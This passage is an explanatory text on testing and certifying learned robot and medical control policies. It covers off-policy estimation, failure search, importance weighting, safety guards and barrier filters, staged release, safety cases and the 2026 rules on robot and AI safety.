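$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde R_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w_iR_i-\bar R_i\big).$$

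Here $\tilde R_j$ is a synthetic return, $w_iR_i$ is a recorded return multiplied by its importance weight, and $\bar R_i$ is the average return of synthetic trajectories that start where recorded trajectory $i$ did. The two halves then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of both results.

In a sepsis simulator, pooling real and synthetic trajectories as if they were the same kind of data gave a 95% interval that was only 0.008 wide and missed the true value. Thousands of biased trajectories had made the estimate look precise. The corrected interval was 1.19 wide and contained the true value, while importance sampling on the real data alone gave widths of 1.48 to 1.58. Over repeated experiments in four settings, the corrected intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time.

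The method has helped less with robots. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, its interval was 281.8 wide, compared with 281.9 for ordinary importance sampling and 271.7 for a bootstrap version. Nearly all of the noise came from the weighted returns, and subtracting synthetic returns did not remove it.

The weights also depend on the old policy's action probabilities, which again may not have been recorded. In an inventory problem where the old policy chose each of 11 actions 9.1% of the time, Mandyam and colleagues shifted ten of those probabilities by two percentage points. The share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 96% to 82%. Even with correct probabilities, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. A laboratory with a working robot arm would therefore do better to run paired trials.

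### Searching for failures

Simulators can also show how a policy fails. Testing conditions at random wastes most runs on cases that are obviously easy or hopeless, so ROBOGATE concentrates on the boundary between them. Kim tested a scripted pick-and-place controller, varying eight conditions, including friction, weight, object size and the number of obstacles. The first 10,000 runs covered the whole range of conditions evenly. Kim then divided each continuous condition into ten bands, kept those where the robot succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, and ran 10,000 more tests there.

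The result is a map of risky conditions. For example, the fitted boundary for a 50% success rate is a friction coefficient of about 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object. (The paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not match its formula.) An engineer could use such a map to exclude slippery, heavy objects from the operating domain.

The controller failed 66.7% of the first 10,000 runs and 36.1% of the second, though only the choice of conditions had changed, so these tests don't establish a failure rate. A factory would see even the first figure only if its objects varied across exactly the ranges that Kim chose.

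### Oversampling rare dangers and reweighting them

The laboratory can still estimate a failure rate from a search if it knows how common each condition is in real use. Suppose 1% of vials arrive wet, and the simulated robot breaks 30% of wet vials and one in 10,000 dry vials. The overall breakage rate is $0.01\times0.3+0.99\times0.0001$, or 0.31%. In 1,000 ordinary simulated attempts, the laboratory would see about three breakages, too few for a good estimate.

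If it makes half of the simulated vials wet instead, it will see about 150 breakages. The raw rate of 15% is nearly 50 times too high, but the laboratory can correct it by weighting each result:

$$\hat q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{h(x_i)}\,F_i .$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 for a breakage and 0 otherwise, $p$ is how common condition $x_i$ is in real use, and $h$ is how common it is in the test. The weight is $0.01/0.5$, or 0.02, for a wet vial and 1.98 for a dry one. With 150 wet breakages and no dry ones, the estimate is 0.30%. Its typical error is about 0.05 percentage points, and ordinary simulation would need around 13,000 attempts to match that error.

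These are also importance weights, but they compare how often conditions occur instead of how often policies choose actions. The laboratory sets the test conditions itself, so it knows $h$ exactly and avoids the problem of unlogged probabilities. The difficulty is now knowing $p$. If 3% of vials really arrive wet, the true breakage rate is 0.91%, three times the estimate, and no number of simulated runs would reveal the mistake. Badithela and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, where researchers have used this kind of sampling to put statistical confidence on a policy's safety but cannot easily model how often real situations occur.

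Weighting the results also cannot make up for conditions that the search never tested. Kim's second 10,000 runs always included at least one obstacle, so they provide no information about a table without obstacles. A laboratory that wants both to search for failures and to estimate the failure rate should reserve some test runs for every condition it expects to encounter.

### Certifying many disturbed conditions at once

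If nobody knows how common each condition is, the laboratory can require the policy to pass in all of them. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for buyers who can run a vendor's policy but not look inside it. The test adds noise to the policy's observations and actions, with three levels of each, giving nine settings. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. The policy passes in a setting if an exact binomial upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

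Counting task failures and safety violations together identifies policies that do well on only one of the two. In one simulated task, a policy trained without safety constraints completed the task in 98.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8% of them. A policy could also stay within the safety limit by ending every episode early, without completing the task.

GS and colleagues divide the 10% error probability by nine so that they can claim all nine bounds hold at once with 90% confidence. In a driving task without noise, their best policy failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes. A single test with a 10% error probability would have given an upper bound of about 4.9%, and the policy would have narrowly passed. The correction raised the bound to 5.1%, so the policy did not pass.

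The same training method did better in a task where a simple robot has to reach a goal:

| Noise | Failure rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |
| 10% on actions | 3.0% | 3.4% | Pass |
| 10% on actions and observations | 68.2% | 69.2% | Fail |

Inaccurate movements did almost no harm, but adding inaccurate observations made the policy perform much worse. This would give a buyer reason to spend money on better sensors before better motors. A bound that holds in every certified setting also holds for any mixture of them, so the buyer doesn't need to know how often each one occurs. But the test covers only the nine settings, and applying it to noise levels in between requires assuming that the failure rate changes smoothly. The method has not yet been tried on a real system.

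The laboratory can check the simulator's findings on the real robot with far fewer trials than random testing would take. If the real robot breaks 30% of wet vials, ten attempts with deliberately wetted vials have a 97% chance of producing at least one breakage. The laboratory would need about 1,000 ordinary attempts to encounter ten wet vials by chance.

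## Deciding on release with guards, staged deployment and a safety case

A few hundred real trials can support an upper bound of around 1% on the breakage rate, but some harms must be much rarer. The vial laboratory might tolerate an occasional broken vial but want broken glass to be within a technician's reach after at most 1 in 10,000 tasks. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this directly would take about 30,000 consecutive tasks without such an event.

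The laboratory can add a guard instead. A separate camera looks for broken glass after every attempt, and the robot's enclosure stays locked if there is any. If the policy breaks a vial in 1 of 100 tasks and the guard misses 1 of 100 breakages, a technician can reach broken glass in

$$0.01\times0.01=0.0001$$

of tasks, or 1 in 10,000. The laboratory can test the two factors separately. If the policy completes 368 attempts without a breakage, its breakage rate is below 1% with 97.5% confidence. If staff deliberately break 368 vials and the guard catches them all, the same goes for its miss rate. The two error probabilities add up to 5%, so 736 tests support the 1-in-10,000 figure with 95% confidence.

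This saving holds only if the deliberate breakages are as hard to spot as the ones the policy causes. Suppose the vials staff broke for the test left obvious shards, but half of the policy's breakages are hairline cracks, and the guard misses half of those. Its miss rate in use is then $0.5\times1\%+0.5\times50\%$, or 25.5%, and a technician can reach broken glass in about 1 in 390 tasks rather than 1 in 10,000.

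The policy and the guard can also fail for the same reason. Condensation might make vials slip and also blur the guard's camera, so the guard would work worst when the policy fails most. Separate equipment helps with some of these cases. NVIDIA describes a robot computer whose safety section is physically isolated from the main processor, with its own power, clocks and connections, and a companion system that watches robots through cameras around the worksite. These are the vendor's own claims. Even on isolated hardware, a policy and a guard that were both trained on images of clear glass may both fail on brown glass.

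### Backup controllers, safe-set filters and failure detectors

One kind of guard is a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify. The learned policy runs the machine until a monitor finds that the backup might soon be unable to keep it safe, and then the backup takes over. In the earlier braking example, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needed 10 centimetres to stop. If the system takes a tenth of a second to notice a hand and apply the brakes, the arm travels another 10 centimetres before it starts to slow, so the handover has to begin while the hand is at least 20 centimetres away.

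A safe-set filter makes smaller corrections. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the situation $x$ that is negative when the system is unsafe and zero or more otherwise. The situations with $h(x)\ge0$ form the safe set. The filter permits an action $u$ only if it satisfies the control barrier condition

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to the margin that is left. A system that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition therefore stays there. When the policy proposes an action $u_\pi$ that breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one:

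$$u^*=\arg\min_u\ \|u-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

Suppose $h$ is the distance from the gripper to a technician's hand and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. If the hand is still, the gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 50 centimetres away, 20 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres, and 2 centimetres per second from 1 centimetre. Following this limit from 50 centimetres inward never requires the arm to slow by more than 2 metres per second squared, which is within the capacity of even the half-worn brakes in the earlier example.

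The condition is harder to satisfy when the hand is moving. If the hand approaches at half a metre per second and is 10 centimetres away, the arm must retreat at 30 centimetres per second. If a rack behind the arm blocks its retreat, no permitted action exists and the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers therefore have to prove that at every state in the safe set, some available action satisfies the condition, which is difficult for a robot with many joints. The filter also needs accurate measurements. If a camera overestimates every distance by 5 centimetres, the filter would let the gripper touch the hand at 10 centimetres per second.

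Such a function is hard to write for a hazard like "the glass is about to crack". For these hazards, a team can train a detector that scores each moment, based for example on unusual forces, unfamiliar images or disagreement between several copies of the policy, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The laboratory can set the threshold by conformal calibration on successful attempts, so that the next successful attempt has at most a 5% chance of causing an alarm.

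That limits only false alarms. To bound the miss rate, the laboratory needs to test the detector on failures. Even if the detector catches 30 out of 30 failures, its miss rate could be as high as 9.5%. An alarm that comes too late to prevent the failure should count as a miss. For example, if the detector gives 50 milliseconds' warning and the gripper takes 200 milliseconds to loosen, the vial still breaks.

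False alarms matter too, because technicians may start to ignore alarms that are usually false. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a policy that fails 1% of the time, 10,000 tasks would produce 495 false alarms and at most 100 real ones, so about five alarms in six would be false.

### A theorem about the guard and a bound on the network

Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, combine a guard backed by a theorem with statistical bounds on a learned policy. Model predictive control uses a model of the machine to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and plans again. This planning is slow, taking 35 milliseconds per decision on average for a simulated robot arm. Clement and colleagues trained a neural network to propose the plans, which cut the time to about 0.4 milliseconds, including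 the guard's checks.

The guard always keeps a backup plan, and each decision works like this:

1. The network proposes a complete sequence of actions.
2. The guard predicts the result with the model. It checks that the machine would respect every limit and end in a region where a simple controller can keep it safe.
3. It compares the proposal's cost, which measures things like effort and distance from the goal, with the backup's cost.
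4. If the proposal passes the safety checks and costs at most slightly more than the backup, the machine carries out its first action. Otherwise it carries out the first action of the backup.
5. The rest of the chosen plan, with one step of the simple controller added at the end, becomes the next backup.

Clement and colleagues prove that the machine then never breaks a limit and eventually reaches its goal, whatever the network proposes, even random movements. If a whole plan is safe, the part that remains after one step is safe too, so the guard always has a safe plan available.

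The theorem assumes that the machine behaves exactly as the model predicts, that the first backup plan is safe, and that the simple controller works in its region. For two of the four simulated machines, a quadcopter and a chain of masses, Clement and colleagues checked the last assumption only on sampled situations, so the guarantee for those two depends on the assumption also holding in situations they didn't sample.

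The statistical bounds address whether the network is useful, which the theorem doesn't show. Clement and colleagues ran each policy from 3,000 random starting points, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 2.5 percentage points. For the robot arm, the guard accepts at least 94.3% of the network's proposals on average, and the total cost differs from that of full planning by at most 2.8% on average, both with 95% confidence. A bad network would worsen these figures, but it would not make the arm less safe in the model.

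The learned policies broke a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the guard and in none with it. But the simulation used the same model that the theorem assumes, so this result mainly confirms that the program implements the theorem correctly and is not evidence about a physical arm. When Clement and colleagues added small sensor errors, of up to a thousandth of a radian in joint position and a similar size in joint speed, full planning succeeded 49 percentage points less often. They state that their guarantee does not cover uncertain measurements, and they have not yet tested the method on hardware.

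A guard can also be so strict that the network contributes almost nothing. When the guard accepted only proposals with a cost no higher than the backup's, it used 4.4% of the network's proposals for the arm. Allowing slightly higher costs raised this to 97.1%. Even then, the network helped only when the initial plan was poor. With a good initial plan, the backup alone matched full planning on the arm, while the network's cost was 0.26% higher. With a poor one, the backup's cost was 71% higher than full planning's, and the network's was only 5% higher.

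### When stopping is itself dangerous

Many guards stop the machine as a last step, which can create a new hazard. If the vial robot needs power to keep its gripper closed, it drops the vial when the power is cut. If an insulin pump shuts off for many hours, a patient with type 1 diabetes can die from lack of insulin. A humanoid that loses power can fall on someone.

The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026) requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them. The machine must also not drop what it is holding if the power fails.

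Humanoid makers are trying different solutions, according to Mint. The founder of Neura Robotics said its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as an unresponsive knee, and collapses onto itself if it can't. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics low in the base. Agility's robots already work in a car-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage.

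A controlled collapse needs its own tests because people's safety now depends partly on it. A humanoid might fold safely when standing still but topple forward when carrying a box at walking speed. Until the maker has tested such cases, the simplest protection is to keep people farther away than the robot could reach if it fell.

### Releasing in stages

Tests and guards can miss a condition that nobody thought of, so the laboratory should limit how much harm such a condition could do before anyone notices. Suppose the policy breaks 5% of vials and staff take a day to realise this. If each robot handles 100 vials a day, 50 robots would break about 250 vials in that time, while one robot would break about five. A sensible first stage is therefore one robot, one type of vial and a technician watching.

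The laboratory should fix its stopping rule before this stage starts. Otherwise staff will be tempted to explain away each breakage, perhaps by deciding that the vial must already have been cracked. The betting idea from earlier lets the laboratory check after every vial. The score starts at 1, and each broken vial multiplies it by 5 and each intact one by 0.96. This is because a breakage is five times as likely at a 5% breakage rate as at 1%, and an intact vial is slightly less likely. The laboratory stops the robot if the score reaches 20.

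If the true breakage rate is 1% or less, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the stage lasts. If the rate is 5%, the score reaches 20 after about 90 vials on average. Two breakages among the first seven vials would be enough to reach it. One unexpected contact with a person should stop every robot running the policy, without any calculation, until the laboratory knows the cause.

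After release, the laboratory has to watch for changes in conditions. Zhao recommends monitoring the actions a medical policy chooses, outcomes across patient groups, how often clinicians override the policy, and the quality of incoming data. A material change should lead to a review, a return to the previous policy or a new trial.

Monitoring inputs can reveal a problem sooner than monitoring harm. The robot in the earlier example broke 30% of wet vials. Suppose a new supplier raises the share of wet vials from 1% to 3%. In 300 vials, the laboratory would expect nine wet ones instead of three, which is unlikely to be due to chance, while expected breakages would rise only from about one to about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

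The policy's success can also change the conditions, because technicians who see the robot perform well may start giving it the awkward vials they used to open by hand.

Each update creates a new policy, which needs a new safety test on fresh data and should go back to an early deployment stage. The guard needs a new test too, because its miss rate depends on how the policy fails. Suppose an update makes the robot grip more firmly, so it stops dropping vials and its breakage rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the remaining breakages are all hairline cracks and the guard misses half of them, a technician can reach broken glass in 1 of 1,000 tasks, which is ten times the rate before the update.

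Changes to cameras, grippers or control software can have the same effect. The laboratory should keep the old policy installed so it can switch back quickly, and check that the old policy still works with the new equipment.

### A safety case for the vial robot

A safety case combines these pieces into an argument that someone outside the team can check. The team states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one. For a six-month pilot, the main claim might be that one robot in this laboratory leaves broken glass within a technician's reach in at most 1 of 10,000 tasks.

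| Supporting claim | Evidence | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The policy breaks at most 1% of vials | 368 real attempts without a breakage (97.5% bound) | The attempts were independent, and future vials will resemble the tested ones |
| The guard misses at most 1% of breakages | 368 deliberate breakages, all caught (97.5% bound) | The policy's own breakages are no harder to spot |
| The enclosure stays locked after an alarm | Inspection, and a test with the power off | Nobody props the door open |
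| Conditions stay as they were in the tests | Daily records of vial types, wet vials and lighting | Nothing important changes outside those records |

Multiplying the first two limits gives 1 in 10,000, and adding their error probabilities gives 5%. The third claim explains why a breakage that the guard catches does no harm, and the fourth explains why test results still apply during the pilot. Estimates from the old policy's logs and from simulation belong in the file as reasons for choosing this policy, but they aren't used in the calculation.

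The robot's arm striking a hand is a separate hazard and needs its own claim. The evidence for that claim is mostly a proof that the safe-set filter keeps the gripper clear of the hand. The proof doesn't use a confidence bound, but the claim depends on assumptions about the brakes, the distance measurements and how fast people move. The laboratory could support those assumptions with regular brake tests and a bound on the camera's errors.

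Setting out the argument this way shows a reviewer which assumptions affect the risk most. If the true breakage rate were 2% instead of 1%, the main risk would double. If the deliberate breakages were too easy to spot, the main risk could be 25 times as high, as in the hairline-crack example. The reviewer should therefore start by asking how staff broke the 368 test vials.

A safety case can also make weak evidence look orderly. The people who write it usually want to release the system, and they can omit a hazard without leaving a visible gap. Someone who gains nothing from the release should review the case and look for missing hazards.

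### What official rules require in late 2026

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, calls for a safety case. It describes what the case should cover but sets no pass mark for safety, so the developer has to choose and defend one.

Standards for newer robots are unfinished. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the UK trade body MTA has published, existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover the hazards of industrial robots that actively balance. The new standard covers industrial robots that could become unstable without power and excludes robots used in homes or hospitals. ISO lists it as a committee draft, and ISO's expert panel expects to publish it by mid-2028.

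ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover AI in safety-critical equipment more generally. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the planned scope includes conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. Many of the guards above are functions of this kind. The part containing worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

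The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. The European Parliament explains that the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A maker that uses such a component as a guard would need this assessment, while a fixed speed limiter would not fall into that category, which gives makers another reason to keep guards simple.

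The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed these requirements and changed how they apply to machinery. Instead of applying the Act's requirements directly, machinery makers will follow AI requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), this change should remove overlapping rules while keeping an equivalent level of protection. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, notes that harmonised machinery standards for AI are not yet available, though the Machinery Regulation's essential safety requirements still apply.

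The Act's high-risk rules apply directly from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component of a medical device, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on sale by then generally comes under those rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The EU's existing medical device rules apply in the meantime.

The Act comes close to requiring a statistical test. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and to judge whether the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable. But it sets no threshold and does not mention a confidence bound. A developer who required a 95% success rate might pass a system that succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, although the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is only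 86.1%.

Rules for automated driving also rely mostly on argument and inspection. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark. Broader UN rules, which a working party approved in draft in January 2026, require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring on the road. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the $3/T$ rule, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to support that limit with 95% confidence, but the EU rules don't require any confidence level.

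US medical device rules include a numerical confidence bound for continuous glucose monitors. The FDA, the US medical regulator, notes that these monitors can send their readings to automated insulin dosing systems. It created this class of device in 2018 and later added it to federal regulations. For adults, the maker must calculate the share of readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre that are within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the true blood value. The lower one-sided 95% confidence bound on that share must exceed 85%, according to Innolitics' *QBJ · Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System, Factory Calibrated*.

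If the readings were independent, 19 accurate readings out of 19 would be just enough, because the lower bound would be 85.4%. A real study needs many more because readings from the same patient are not independent, and because the rule also requires the study to represent all intended users and the sensor's whole measuring range.

This bound covers only the sensor, so a dosing policy could receive an accurate reading of 65 and still give too much insulin. The developer would have to propose a limit on low blood sugar for the policy and the evidence to support it. The FDA can also approve in advance a plan for future changes to AI software, including how the developer will test each change. A developer could use such a plan to commit to a confidence bound that every update must meet.
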